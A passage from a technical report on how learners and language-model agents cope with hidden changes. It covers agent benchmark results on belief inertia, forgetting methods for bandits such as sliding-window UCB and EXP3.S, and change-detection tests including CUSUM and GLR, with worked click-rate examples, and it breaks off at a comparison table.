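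*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 256 scenarios from fields such as finance and health care. A hidden rule determines which of four actions is best in each case, and the agent can probe the rule with cases of its own design. Partway through, without notice, a new factor replaces one in the rule and another factor's effect reverses. On a scale where random choice scores 0 and perfect choice 100, accuracy fell at the change by an average of 26.9 points among the six models that had learned enough for their accuracy to fall. At the end, all six were still 6.9 to 19.2 points below their earlier level.

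The researchers also asked each agent, before the change and again at the end, which factors mattered and in which direction. The two assessments were identical in 36.3% of eligible episodes. The share was 65.6% for GPT-6 Luna and 54.2% for Qwen3.8-27B. An identical assessment shows that the agent still described the rule the same way after the change had made that description false, though it may have seen its scores fall and failed to find the cause.

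The five most accurate models differed widely in how much they probed and in how well they identified what had changed:

| Model | Accuracy | Distinct probes per episode | Old probes repeated after the change | Change recognition score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.3 | 88 | 10.3 | 63.7 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 61.9 | 99 | 7.0 | 47.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 52.9 | 113 | 16.0 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.7 | 42 | 5.5 | 25.9 |
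| GPT-6 Luna | 35.1 | 23 | 0.7 | 10.0 |

Luna hardly ever repeated an old probe, so it rarely had a direct before-and-after comparison. DeepSeek repeated the most and still recognized less than Gemini. Forcing all the models to probe raised the average number of distinct probes from 33.9 to 53.8, but accuracy fell by 2 points. More probing is not enough here because an agent must choose informative probes and work out the new rule from several results, whereas in the calendar tests one look at the stored event reveals the mistake. Agents had the most trouble with the reversed factor. In 17.7% of episodes they identified the replacement in full but missed the reversal, while the opposite happened in 4.1%.

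An agent can also fail to notice contrary evidence within a single step. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) examined 100 cases from a simulated household in which an agent's reasoning ignored what it had just observed. Probes of the agent's beliefs found that it had no strong belief before acting, held a strong and wrong one immediately afterwards, and corrected it little when the observation contradicted it. The paper calls this belief inertia, although here there is no large body of old data outweighing the new observation. The researchers selected cases in which the agent ignored its observation, so the cases illustrate how this happens but not how common it is.

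### Noticing without revising the plan

Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, studied agents that work through the command line. Their system, AGNI, takes a task that an agent has solved and finds an assumption behind the solution (for example, that a certain folder is writable). It then changes the environment so that the assumption fails. The instructions and the test for success stay the same, and AGNI keeps only altered tasks that can still be solved.

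Seven models attempted each version five times. On the set with the highest success rates, which had 140 pairs of tasks, average success fell from 84.1% on the original versions to 53.4% on the altered ones. On the set with the lowest, it fell from 56.2% to 39.8%. Success on the original tasks poorly predicted how well a model adapted. On the 140 pairs, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded more often than DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the original versions (94.5% versus 89.4%) but less often on the altered ones (61.9% versus 74.2%).

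The agents had usually encountered the change. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognized that something was different in 80.6% and 80.0% of attempts, respectively. But GPT-5.5 diagnosed the cause in 78.5% of attempts and revised its strategy in 77.5%, while Grok-4.20 did so in only 55.3% and 47.1%. Weaker models more often retried what had just failed. GPT-5.5 also assigned these labels and helped to build the tasks, which could have inflated its figures. However, success was measured separately with fixed test scripts, and GPT-5.5 still succeeded on 74.5% of altered tasks, compared with 35.5% for Grok-4.20. When the instructions stated exactly what had changed, the models recovered an average of 71.7% of the lost performance, so some of the loss remained even when the agents knew about the change from the start.

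Other studies describe the same behaviour. In *STT-Arena* (2026), agents kept repeating nearly identical tool calls after the environment had changed, in one case for a blocked route. In one of Xu and colleagues' runs, an agent noticed that a field had disappeared from the calendar tool's definition but used it anyway because the tool had accepted it before.

Training can reduce the problem. Singh and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B by rewarding successful attempts. Training on 8,000 ordinary tasks raised success on new ordinary tasks from 36.3% to 56.9%, but on altered ones only from 7.1% to 11.1%. When altered tasks made up half of the training set, success on altered tasks reached between 27.6% and 29.5%, with no real loss on ordinary ones. Requiring the model to label each action, for instance as inspecting, diagnosing or revising, brought success on altered tasks to 37.9%. Little of the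 improvement carried over to a harder set of tasks, where success on altered versions rose from 2.7% to 5.0%.

### How far the bandit explanation carries over

The argument about neglected arms applies well to language-model agents, because the trade-off that Garivier and Moulines proved holds for any policy, however it stores its history. Documentation that an agent never opens is like an arm that it never tries. Mendelson and Tadmor's constructions, by contrast, depend on the exact formulas of three algorithms, so they prove nothing about language models.

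The idea that old data outweighs new data fits language-model agents less well. In *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, Ye (2026) gave agents three interchangeable groups of scheduling tools, only one of which worked at a time. The working group could change after turns 15, 40 and 65. Calls to the other groups failed visibly, and the whole history stayed in context. After a switch to a group that had never worked before, Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite called no working tool in 57% of turns. GPT-5.5 mostly hedged by calling several groups at once, and completed 87% of turns.

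Ye then added an instruction to reuse the tool that last succeeded and to change groups after a failure. The accuracy score multiplies together the shares of calls that went to the working group after each scheduled switch point. With the instruction, it rose from 0.38 to 0.74 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and from 0.14 to 0.86 for GPT-5.5. An instruction can't separate old rewards from new ones once they have been averaged together, so these two models already had the evidence in usable form and lacked a rule for acting on it. The same instruction did little for MiMo-V2.5 (0.13 to 0.15) or Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite (0.25 to 0.32), so weaker models have a more basic problem than a missing rule.

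In the calendar tests, the harm grew with the amount of experience, as it does for an averaging learner. But a single earlier task caused most of the harm, and further tasks made the agents look things up even less.

Language models also start with beliefs that don't come from past rewards. In *Semantic Bandits* (2026), Qwen3-32B had a normalized regret of 0.00 on a three-armed bandit with helpful arm names and 0.79 with misleading ones. For Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the figures were 0.13 and 0.27. The agents in the AGNI tests never worked in the unaltered environment first, so their faulty assumptions came from training. Their situation resembles that of a policy warm-started from bad archived data more than that of a policy that still favours an arm whose rewards have fallen.

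Agents that store summaries instead of full histories come closer to the running average. Run and Ding warn that a summary turns many observations into advice that still sounds authoritative after it has become wrong. The evidence is mixed. In *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), agents played games with hidden rules over several episodes. With Kimi K3, keeping raw histories gave an average score of 48.0, compared with 40.4 for a method that stores written lessons, but a method that rewrites the agent's instructions also reached 48.0. With Claude Opus 5, rewriting the instructions scored 51.3, compared with 48.2 for raw histories. In the calendar tests, outdated notes did less damage than an outdated conversation, apparently because agents with notes consulted the documentation more often.

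*Learn2Play Bench* also covers stronger models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. In its logs, Claude Opus 5 and Qwen 3.8 Max revised their account of a game when an observation contradicted it, while weaker models sometimes repeated actions that had stopped working. But the rules of each game stay fixed, so the benchmark tests learning rather than the response to a hidden change. The newest results on hidden changes are for smaller or cheaper models such as GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which both lost accuracy and did not fully regain it.

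## Can a learner cope by forgetting old data?

The simplest remedy for belief inertia is to forget old data without testing whether anything has changed. A learner can shrink the weight of each reward as it ages (discounting), use only the most recent rounds (a sliding window), or discard everything at fixed intervals (scheduled restarts). Each method needs a setting for how fast to forget, and the best setting depends on how much the environment changes, which the learner usually doesn't know.

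### Discounting and sliding windows

Discounted UCB multiplies the weight of every past observation by a factor γ, slightly below 1, in each round. In the version that Garivier and Moulines analysed, the index of arm $k$ after $t$ rounds is

$$I_k=\frac{S_k}{N_k}+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{N_k}},\qquad S_k=\sum_{s\le t,\;a_s=k}\gamma^{\,t-s}x_s,\qquad N_k=\sum_{s\le t,\;a_s=k}\gamma^{\,t-s}.$$

Here $x_s$ is the reward in round $s$, $n$ is the sum of $N_k$ over all arms, and $c$ is a constant. The learner stores only $S_k$ and $N_k$ for each arm. After each round it multiplies all these values by γ, then adds the new reward to $S_k$ and 1 to $N_k$ for the arm it picked. At γ = 0.99, a reward from 100 rounds ago counts about 37% as much as a new one, and the total weight of all the data never exceeds that of 100 new observations.

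Sliding-window UCB counts the last $w$ rounds in full and ignores the rest:

$$I_k=\hat{x}_k(w)+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln \min(w,t)}{N_k(w)}},$$

where $\hat{x}_k(w)$ and $N_k(w)$ are the arm's average reward and number of trials within the window. An arm with no trials in the window gets an infinite index, so the learner tries it at once. This method has to store the last $w$ choices and rewards, because it must know what to drop.

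Both methods limit how long old data can delay a switch. When offer A's rate falls from 60% to 30%, a site that follows the full average needs half as many new showings of A as it has old ones before it switches. With a window of 300 it needs about 100, and with γ = 0.99 about 40, however long A's history is. Forgetting also keeps a rise in B's click rate from going unnoticed for long, because B's bonus grows as its old showings drop out of the window, until the site shows B again.

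The bonus grows in the same way when nothing has changed. Suppose A stays at 60%, B stays at 50%, and $w$ is 1,000. The two indices are level when B has about 250 of the last 1,000 showings, at 0.50 + 0.24 for B and 0.60 + 0.14 for A. If B's share falls below that, its index overtakes A's. The site therefore keeps showing the worse offer to a quarter of its visitors for as long as it runs:

| Window length | Visitors who see B | Clicks lost per 1,000 visitors |
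|---|---|---|
| 100 | 39% | 39 |
| 1,000 | 25% | 25 |
| 10,000 | 9% | 9 |

Over 100,000 visitors with no change in click rates, UCB with a window of 1,000 loses about 2,500 clicks. Plain UCB loses about 170, because it keeps everything it learns about B. Mendelson and Tadmor proved that for a fixed gap between the arms and a fixed, sufficiently long window, the windowed learner's loss grows in proportion to $T$.

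Experiments differ on how much forgetting hurts performance while the environment is stable. In simulations by *Empirical Comparison of Forgetting Mechanisms for UCB-based Algorithms* (2025), discounted UCB's regret grew linearly even in a stationary environment, while sliding-window UCB recovered after each change and then added little regret. The paper attributes the linear growth to discounting itself, but a short window has the same flaw, so the difference is probably due largely to the settings. *NCCL-BOT* (2026), which applies bandits to Nvidia's library for communication between GPUs, found that discounting did negligible harm in a stationary environment. After an abrupt swap of the arms, discounting cut the loss of a softmax learner (which picks arms at random but favours those with higher averages) from 31.6% to 6.0%, but cut plain UCB's only from 6.6% to 5.9%.

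### Restarts and the variation budget

A learner with scheduled restarts runs an ordinary bandit method for $L$ rounds, erases everything and begins again. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, analysed such a method for environments with a variation budget $V$. The budget is an upper limit on total movement, where each round contributes the largest change in any arm's mean reward:

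$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\max_k\,|\mu_{k,t+1}-\mu_{k,t}|\;\le\;V.$$

A fall in A's rate from 60% to 30% uses 0.3 of the budget whether it happens in one round or over 3,000 rounds. Counting change-points would give one change in the first case and 3,000 in the second.

The proof by Wei and Srivastava (2021), in *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits*, shows where the best restart interval comes from. Learning $K$ arms afresh costs about $\sqrt{KL}$ per block, and there are $T/L$ blocks. Within a block, the cost of using outdated rewards is at most about $L$ times the movement in that block, which adds up to $LV$ over the run. The total is of order

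$$T\sqrt{K/L}+LV,$$

and the two terms balance at $L=K^{1/3}(T/V)^{2/3}$, for a regret of order $(KV)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, which matches the lower bound for drift given earlier. Besbes and colleagues proved that bound with an environment that draws a new best arm at random in every block and gives it a lead too small to identify before the block ends.

They also simulated their method with two arms whose rates rose and fell in smooth waves. With a fixed budget, regret grew roughly as $T^{0.70}$, close to the predicted $T^{2/3}$. When the budget grew with the square root of $T$, the measured exponent was 0.92 rather than the predicted 0.83, which suggests that runs of up to 40,000 rounds were too short to show the theoretical rate.

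### What the designer must know beforehand

For a run of 10,000 rounds with two arms and rewards between 0 and 1, the recommended settings are as follows:

| Method | What it must know | Recommended setting |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted UCB | $T$ and the number of changes | γ = 0.9975 for 1 change, 0.9875 for 25 |
| Sliding-window UCB | $T$ and the number of changes | $w$ ≈ 607 for 1 change, 121 for 25 |
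| Scheduled restarts | $T$ and the variation budget | $L$ ≈ 820 for $V$ = 0.6, 180 for $V$ = 6 |

The window length comes from Garivier and Moulines's bound on how often sliding-window UCB picks an inferior arm. With $N$ changes, the bound is roughly

$$C\,\frac{T\ln w}{w}+wN,$$

where $C$ grows as the gap between the arms shrinks. The first term is the cost of re-exploration, and the second allows for $w$ bad rounds after every change. If the designer expects one change and gets 25, the second term alone is 607 × 25, or about 15,000. That exceeds the length of the run, so the guarantee is empty. If the designer expects 25 changes and none occurs, the site in the running example loses about 380 clicks over 10,000 visitors, compared with about 90 for plain UCB.

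In an approach called Bandit-over-Bandit, a second bandit learner chooses the window length or restart interval, treating each candidate value as an arm. Hu, Yao and colleagues (2026) report in *Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Linear Bandits via Misspecification Reductions* that this adds a term of order $T^{3/4}$ to the regret in an established analysis of linear bandits. For a million rounds, that term is about 32,000, ignoring constants, compared with 10,000 for $T^{2/3}$, so not knowing the budget can add more regret than the drift does.

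A single forgetting rate also applies equally to knowledge that is still correct and knowledge that is out of date. *PEARL* (2026) tested a discounted neural version of UCB on a task in which only some preferences changed. It judged a discount factor of γ = 0.99 too aggressive and γ = 0.999 too mild. Its own method, which forgets only where predictions fail, scored 0.641, against 0.615 for the milder setting. The paper tested no values between 0.99 and 0.999, although it concludes that no suitable middle value exists. A learner can also limit needless forgetting by keeping a discounted estimate in reserve until there is evidence of change, as a later section discusses.

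### A lower bound for every window length

Better tuning can't fully rescue sliding-window UCB. Mendelson and Tadmor proved that for every window length from $K$ to $T$, there is an environment with at most one change-point in which its regret is at least

$$\frac{1}{20}\min\Big\{T,\;(K\ln T)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}\Big\}.$$

Ignoring logarithmic factors, the regret of sliding-window UCB is at least $T^{2/3}$, while EXP3.S guarantees $T^{1/2}$ over the same class of environments. Sliding-window UCB therefore has the growth rate that is unavoidable under general drift, even when the environment changes at most once.

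The proof uses one environment where short windows do badly and another where long ones do. In the first, which never changes, arm 1 always pays a small amount $\Delta$ and the other arms pay 0. With two arms, a million rounds, $w$ = 1,000 and $\Delta$ = 0.176, arm 2's bonus is above 0.303 whenever it has fewer than 150 trials in a full window. Arm 1 then has more than 850 trials, so its index is below 0.176 + 0.127 = 0.303, and the learner must pick arm 2. Every pick of arm 1 therefore requires at least 150 trials of arm 2 in the preceding 1,000 rounds. Each trial leaves the window after 1,000 rounds, so the learner has to keep making new ones. By a counting argument, at least 3/23 of the rounds after the first 1,000 go to arm 2, for a regret of about 23,000.

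The gap is chosen to suit the window. If the gap were much larger, the learner would need fewer trials of arm 2, and if it were much smaller, the learner would lose less reward on each trial.

Long windows do badly in an environment with one change, built like the earlier trap for plain UCB. Every arm gives a reward of 0 at first. If the learner picks an inferior arm just after the change, it stays with that arm until the old zeros begin to leave the window, so the regret is proportional to $w$. The regret is at least about 70 for $w$ = 1,000. For $w$ = 100,000 it is at least about 7,600, while the bound from the unchanging environment falls to about 2,700. The two bounds are equal, at about 3,800, when the window is roughly 50,000 rounds.

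This result is consistent with the bound of order $\sqrt{T\ln T}$ that Garivier and Moulines proved for a fixed number of changes. They hold the gap between the arms fixed as $T$ grows, and the constant in their bound grows as the gap shrinks. Mendelson and Tadmor let the gap depend on $T$ and $w$. With the window that Garivier and Moulines recommend, about $2\sqrt{T\ln T}$, the worst-case regret is at least of order $T^{3/4}$.

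The theorem covers only standard sliding-window UCB, not discounted UCB, although *Self-Concordant Analysis of Generalized Linear Bandits with Forgetting* (2020) derived upper bounds of the same form for discounting and windows. It also doesn't cover windows combined with a change detector, or show how the regret grows with the number of changes. The best possible dependence on the number of arms is also an open question.

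### How EXP3.S keeps every arm in play

Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002), in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, designed EXP3.S for rewards that may follow any pattern at all, including one that an adversary has chosen. Each arm has a weight $u_i$, which starts at 1. In every round the learner picks arm $i$ with probability

$$p_i=(1-\eta)\frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}+\frac{\eta}{K},$$

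so no arm's probability ever drops below $\eta/K$. The learner then divides the reward it receives by the probability of the arm it picked. An arm with a 5% chance of selection gets credit for 20 times its reward, which makes up for the rounds in which the learner passed it over. All other arms get zero credit. With $\hat{x}_i$ for the credit, the update is

$$u_i\;\leftarrow\;u_i\,e^{\eta \hat{x}_i/K}+\frac{e\,\alpha}{K}\sum_j u_j.$$

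The last term gives every arm a small share of the total weight in each round. Without it, the method is plain EXP3, which also has belief inertia because its weights reflect all past rewards. If A has led B by 10 percentage points for 5,000 rounds and then falls 20 points behind, EXP3 needs about 2,500 rounds to rank B above A, ignoring chance variation. With weight sharing, and $\eta$ and $\alpha$ tuned for one change in 10,000 rounds, B's weight never settles below about 5% of A's. After the change, B catches up in about 500 rounds, however long A was ahead.

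EXP3.S also has a smaller regret bound when the designer knows the number of changes. If the best arm stays the same within each of $S$ periods, the bound is of order $\sqrt{SKT\ln(KT)}$ when the designer knows $S$, and $S\sqrt{KT\ln(KT)}$ otherwise. For 25 periods, the second bound is five times the first. With at most one change, $S$ is at most 2, so not knowing it makes little difference to the bound.

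EXP3.S's better growth rate is little reason to choose it in practice. For two arms, one change and a million rounds, its proven upper bound on regret is about 21,000, far above the lower bound of 3,800 that the two trap environments give for the best window. With the published constants, the general lower bound for sliding-window UCB exceeds the upper bound for EXP3.S only after about ten trillion rounds. Both constants are loose, so the true regrets may cross much earlier, but windows and discounting do better in simulations of ordinary length. In Garivier and Moulines's test with two abrupt changes, both forgetting methods found the new best arm much sooner than a tuned EXP3.S. In *NCCL-BOT*, plain EXP3 and three other methods for adversarial rewards were the weakest learners in every setting. *Agent57* (2020), which outperformed the human benchmark on Atari games, used a simplified sliding-window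 UCB with some random exploration.

### Steady drift

Forgetting makes the most sense when change never stops. Suppose the site has shown A 1,000 times at 60%, and A's rate then declines steadily to 30% over 3,000 showings, falling below B's 50% after the first 1,000. The average over A's full history takes about 1,730 more showings to fall below 50%, and the site loses about 150 clicks in that time. A window of 300 lags by only 150 showings and loses about one click, because A is still barely worse than B when the site switches. The short window's estimate has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so the site may switch too early or switch back, but these mistakes lose few clicks while the two rates are close.

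Because A's rate declines gradually, a test for change has no single moment to find. It could raise an alarm once the decline is large enough, but the data collected after the restart would immediately start to go out of date. Detection also takes many samples. *NCCL-BOT* notes that the tuning rule of one detection method, M-UCB, called for several hundred to over a thousand samples per arm in its setting, and A's rate would fall by 10 points during 1,000 showings. An experiment later in this report compares detection with down-weighting of old data under drift.

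In Garivier and Moulines's simulation with one smoothly cycling arm, discounted and sliding-window UCB tracked the cycles about equally well, and both had lower regret than plain UCB and EXP3.S. A learner can also cope by restarting. *Smooth Non-Stationary Bandits* (2023) studied a restarting policy for one changing arm and one static arm. After each restart, the policy picks the changing arm until an exploration budget runs out, then picks the static arm until the next restart. When well tuned, it achieves the best possible order of regret for two degrees of smoothness.

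If drift continues at a constant rate, no method can make the average loss vanish. The variation budget then grows in proportion to $T$, and Besbes and colleagues' lower bound implies that the worst-case regret does too. If the rates can move by $v$ per round, the unavoidable worst-case loss per round is of order $(Kv)^{1/3}$, so halving the speed of the drift reduces that loss by only about a fifth.

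## How does a sequential test detect a change?

A learner that discards old data on a schedule loses reward even when its environment is stable, because it has to keep relearning what it discarded. If it tested for change instead, it could keep all its data until the test raised an alarm, and then start again. But the test has to run after every observation or nearly every one, and ordinary significance tests are unreliable when used that way.

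### Why repeating an ordinary test fails

Suppose the site wants to know whether 60% of visitors still click offer A. In an ordinary test, it fixes the sample size beforehand. With 100 showings and a 5% significance level, the site declares a change if it counts 50 clicks or fewer, or 70 or more. If A's rate is still 60%, the site wrongly declares a change about 5% of the time.

Each further test adds another chance of a false alarm. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) lists the probability of at least one false alarm when researchers repeat a 5% test at equal intervals on accumulating data. It is 8% with two tests, 14% with five, 19% with ten, 37% with 100 and 53% with 1,000. Ten tests on separate data would give 40%. The probability is lower for accumulating data because successive tests share most of their observations, but it keeps rising and reaches 100%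 with unlimited testing. This is because the gap between the average and the true rate, measured in standard errors, eventually exceeds any fixed limit.

Repeated testing can still produce too many false positives when experimenters add a second condition for stopping or test only at intervals. *Always Valid Inference* (Johari, Pekelis and Walsh, 2015) simulated experimenters who stopped only if the result was significant and a sample-size calculator showed they had enough data for the effect seen so far. After 10,000 observations, their false-positive rate was still more than twice the nominal rate. In the survey simulations in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026), testing after every 10 respondents, from 100 to 2,500, gave a false positive in about 35% of runs.

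If the number of tests is fixed in advance, using a stricter significance level for each test brings the overall false-alarm rate back to 5%. Pocock's level is 1.58% for five tests and 1.06% for ten. In a lymphoma trial Pocock used as an example, tumours shrank in 23 of 67 patients on one drug combination and 31 of 59 on another. This difference would have been significant at the 5% level in a single test, but it did not meet the 1.58% level required in the last of five planned tests. In *Let Them Peek* (2026), Perini, Garrard and colleagues designed stopping limits for daily checks of online experiments at Meta. On about 2,000 experiments, the limits cut the average duration by 43% compared with a fixed 14 days.

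A deployed learner has no set end date, so it can't divide its allowed error rate among a known number of tests. A test on A's full history also has belief inertia, so it takes longer to detect a change as the history grows. If A's rate falls from 60% to 30% after 1,000 showings, its average takes about 106 more showings to differ significantly from 60% at the 5% level, ignoring chance variation. After 10,000 showings, it takes about 325.

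### CUSUM: add up the evidence and reset at zero

Quality-control engineers have dealt with this problem since the 1920s. Their earliest method, the Shewhart chart, judges each batch of products separately, much like the block-counting alarm in the first section. This avoids inertia, but evidence from one batch doesn't carry over to the next. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed the cumulative sum (CUSUM) procedure, which carries evidence forward without letting old history outweigh recent evidence.

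CUSUM scores each observation $x$ by its log-likelihood ratio,

$$z=\ln\frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)},$$

where $f_0(x)$ is the probability of the observation before the change and $f_1(x)$ its probability afterwards. For a fall from 60% to 30%, a click scores ln(0.3/0.6) = −0.69, and a visitor who ignores the offer scores ln(0.7/0.4) = +0.56. The average score is −0.19 per showing while A's rate is 60% and +0.18 once it is 30%.

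A plain running total of these scores would still have inertia. After 1,000 showings at 60% it would stand at about −192, and after the fall it would need about 1,045 more showings just to climb back to zero. CUSUM therefore resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative:

$$W_n=\max(0,\;W_{n-1}+z_n),\qquad W_0=0.$$

It raises an alarm when $W_n$ reaches a threshold $b$.

Page arrived at this rule by repeating the sequential probability ratio test. That test adds up the same scores until the total reaches an upper limit, which gives the verdict "changed", or a lower limit, which gives the verdict "unchanged". Page restarted the test after every "unchanged" verdict and set the lower limit to zero. The textbook chapter *Change Detection Algorithms* notes that he chose zero by intuition and that later proofs showed it was the best choice.

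The following table shows CUSUM step by step with a threshold of 4. A's rate falls after visitor 10. The responses are invented to match the two rates. Six of the first ten visitors click, and three of every ten click after that. C stands for a click and N for no click.

| Visitors | Responses | CUSUM after each visitor |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | C C N C N | 0, 0, 0.56, 0, 0.56 |
| 6–10 | N C C N C | 1.12, 0.43, 0, 0.56, 0 |
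| 11–15 | N N C N N | 0.56, 1.12, 0.43, 0.99, 1.55 |
| 16–20 | N C N N C | 2.10, 1.41, 1.97, 2.53, 1.84 |
| 21–25 | N N C N N | 2.40, 2.96, 2.26, 2.82, 3.38 |
| 26–29 | N C N N | 3.94, 3.25, 3.81, 4.37 |

Before the fall, the statistic rises briefly and drops back to zero. Afterwards it rises by 1.84 every ten visitors and passes 4 at visitor 29, which is 19 showings after the change. CUSUM also estimates when the change happened, from the last time the statistic was at zero, which here is visitor 10. When the site restarts, it can keep the 19 responses after that visitor. With real data, the estimate would usually be some distance from the true change-point.

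At 0.18 per showing, the statistic takes about 22 showings on average to climb from zero to 4. The length of A's history doesn't affect this delay, because the statistic stays near zero while the rate is 60%. The full-history average, by contrast, responds more slowly the more old showings it contains. *Change Detection Algorithms* describes CUSUM as a sliding window of random size. The window runs back to the last reset, so its length depends on the data.

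The threshold controls how easily chance can trigger an alarm. With a threshold of 4, eight visitors in a row who ignore A are enough. A threshold of 2 would have raised the alarm earlier, at visitor 16, but four such visitors in a row could then have caused a false alarm, a trade-off covered in a later section. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the mean of noisy data rises after 500 observations by a tenth of a standard deviation, too little to see in a plot. CUSUM with a threshold of 2 detected the rise 60 observations later, while a threshold of 1 gave a false alarm at observation 112. The delay of 60 was lucky, because the statistic gains only 0.005 per observation on average after such a small change, so the average delay would be well over 100.

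#### What CUSUM has to know

CUSUM needs both rates in advance, and a wrong guess about the new rate can make it miss a change. Suppose the site sets up the test for a fall to 30%, but A falls to 45%. The average score is then −0.004 per showing, so the statistic does not trend upward, even though A is now worse than B. With these scores, CUSUM responds reliably only to rates below about 44.7%.

It is safer to design the test for the smallest fall worth detecting. If the site sets the new rate at 45% and keeps the threshold of 4, a fall to 45% takes about 88 showings to detect. A fall to 30% takes about 29, compared with 22 if the site had set the new rate at 30%. The site also needs a second CUSUM to detect a rise in A's rate, because extra clicks only hold the first one at zero.

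A test usually estimates the old rate from data. *Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary Bandits* (Besson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2019) describes CUSUM-UCB, a bandit method that estimates it from an arm's first $M$ rewards. With $M$ = 25, the site would overestimate A's rate by 10 percentage points or more about 15% of the time. If it estimated the rate at 70% and watched for a fall to 40%, the average score before any change would be −0.06 instead of −0.19, and false alarms would be much more frequent.

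### Shiryaev-Roberts: sum over all possible change-points

CUSUM's value is also the largest total score over all possible starting points of the change, so it reflects only the most convincing one. The Shiryaev-Roberts procedure adds up the evidence for all of them. It uses the likelihood ratios themselves, without logarithms:

$$R_n=\sum_{k=1}^{n}\prod_{i=k}^{n}\frac{f_1(x_i)}{f_0(x_i)},$$

where $k$ is the first observation after the supposed change. The sum has a simple recursion,

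$$R_n=(1+R_{n-1})\,\frac{f_1(x_n)}{f_0(x_n)},\qquad R_0=0.$$

After each visitor, the site adds 1 to a running total to account for the possibility that the change has just happened. It then halves the total if the visitor clicked, or multiplies it by 1.75 if they didn't. The total needs no reset, because the product for a mistaken starting point shrinks towards zero as more data arrive.

For the 29 visitors in the table, $R_n$ is 4.4 just before the fall and 691 at the end. The starting point that CUSUM selects, visitor 11, contributes only 79 of the 691. Most of the rest comes from nearby starting points that fit the data almost as well. A threshold of 500 would also have raised the alarm at visitor 29.

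The procedure has a Bayesian origin. In 1963 Albert Shiryaev assumed that a change has the same small probability $p$ of happening at each observation, if it hasn't happened already. Karunamuni and Zhang explain in *Empirical Bayes Detection of a Change in Distribution* that his solution is to stop once the probability that the change has occurred passes a fixed level. When $p$ is small, the odds that it has occurred are approximately $pR_n$. Assuming A's rate has a one-in-1,000 chance of falling at each visitor, the probability that it has fallen is about 41% at visitor 29, so a site with a 90% threshold would wait longer. S. W. Roberts studied the version without a prior in 1966. Wang and Xie (2022) describe it in *Sequential change-point detection* as the limit of Shiryaev's rule when changes become extremely rare.

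Shiryaev-Roberts needs the same two rates as CUSUM, so a wrong guess causes similar trouble.

### GLR: scan every split of the history

The generalized likelihood ratio (GLR) test estimates the unknown rates from the data. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, studied simple rules of this type for the case in which the old distribution is known and the new one is not. Besson and colleagues use a version for rewards between 0 and 1 that needs neither rate. It divides the history at every possible point $s$ and measures how much better two separate averages fit than a single one:

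$$G_n=\max_{1\le s<n}\Big[s\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat\mu_{1:s},\hat\mu_{1:n})+(n-s)\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat\mu_{s+1:n},\hat\mu_{1:n})\Big],$$

where $\hat\mu_{i:j}$ is the average of observations $i$ to $j$ and

$$\mathrm{kl}(x,y)=x\ln\frac{x}{y}+(1-x)\ln\frac{1-x}{1-y}$$

measures how poorly a rate of $y$ explains data with an average of $x$. It is zero when the two are equal. The test raises an alarm when $G_n$ reaches $\ln(n^{3/2}/\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the intended limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm. Besson and colleagues recommend this threshold on the basis of simulations. The one for which they proved the limit is higher.

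Suppose A's rate falls to 30% after 1,000 showings at 60%, and $\delta$ is 5%. After 80 more showings, the overall average is 57.8%. Splitting the history at the true change-point gives

1,000 × 0.00102 + 80 × 0.157 = 13.6,

just above the threshold of 13.5. If A has 10,000 old showings, the test needs about 93 new ones instead of 80. The small increase comes from the threshold, which rises slowly with $n$. GLR is slower here than CUSUM with its threshold of 4, but the comparison isn't like for like, because a 5% limit on false alarms over the whole run is much stricter.

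GLR also needs enough data from before the change. Ignoring chance variation, if A had only 20 showings at 60% before the fall, splitting the history there would never give a statistic above 3.8, however many showings followed. The threshold is already 7.5 at the twentieth showing. Missing such an early change does little harm, because A's average, with only 20 old showings in it, falls below B's 50% after 10 new ones.

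### Computing cost and shortcuts

CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts each store one number and update it with a few operations per observation. GLR evaluates every split again after each observation. With running totals, each split takes little work, but 10,000 showings of A require about 50 million split calculations, compared with 10,000 updates for CUSUM. More elaborate tests can require far more computation. Besson and colleagues report that the test in AdSwitch, another bandit method, takes on the order of $t^3$ operations per arm in round $t$, or about a billion at round 1,000.

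The easiest way to reduce the computation is to run GLR only after every tenth showing and consider only every tenth split, which cuts the site's 50 million calculations to about 500,000. The false-alarm guarantee still holds, since the reduced test can raise an alarm only where the full test would also raise one. In Besson and colleagues' experiments, the extra regret was negligible.

A window-limited GLR considers only change-points within the last $w$ observations. According to Wang and Xie, this loses little if $w$ is at least $\ln\gamma/D$, where $\gamma$ is the desired average number of observations before a false alarm and $D$ is the average score per observation after the smallest change of interest. For $\gamma$ = 10,000, the site needs a window of about 50 showings to detect a fall to 30%, or about 200 for a fall to 45%. The right length therefore depends on the size of the change,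 which is unknown, as Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2023) point out in *E-detectors*. M-UCB uses a window test that takes less computation and compares the average of the first half of the window with the average of the second.

The site can also keep CUSUM's recursion without fixing the new rate by running several CUSUMs side by side, for example for falls to 50%, 45% and 30%. An adaptive CUSUM instead estimates the new rate from recent observations and uses the estimate to score the next one. The estimate must exclude the observation being scored, because a rate fitted to that observation would make it look like evidence of change even when the rate had not changed.

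The methods compare as follows for click data:

| Method | What it must know | Work per observation | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
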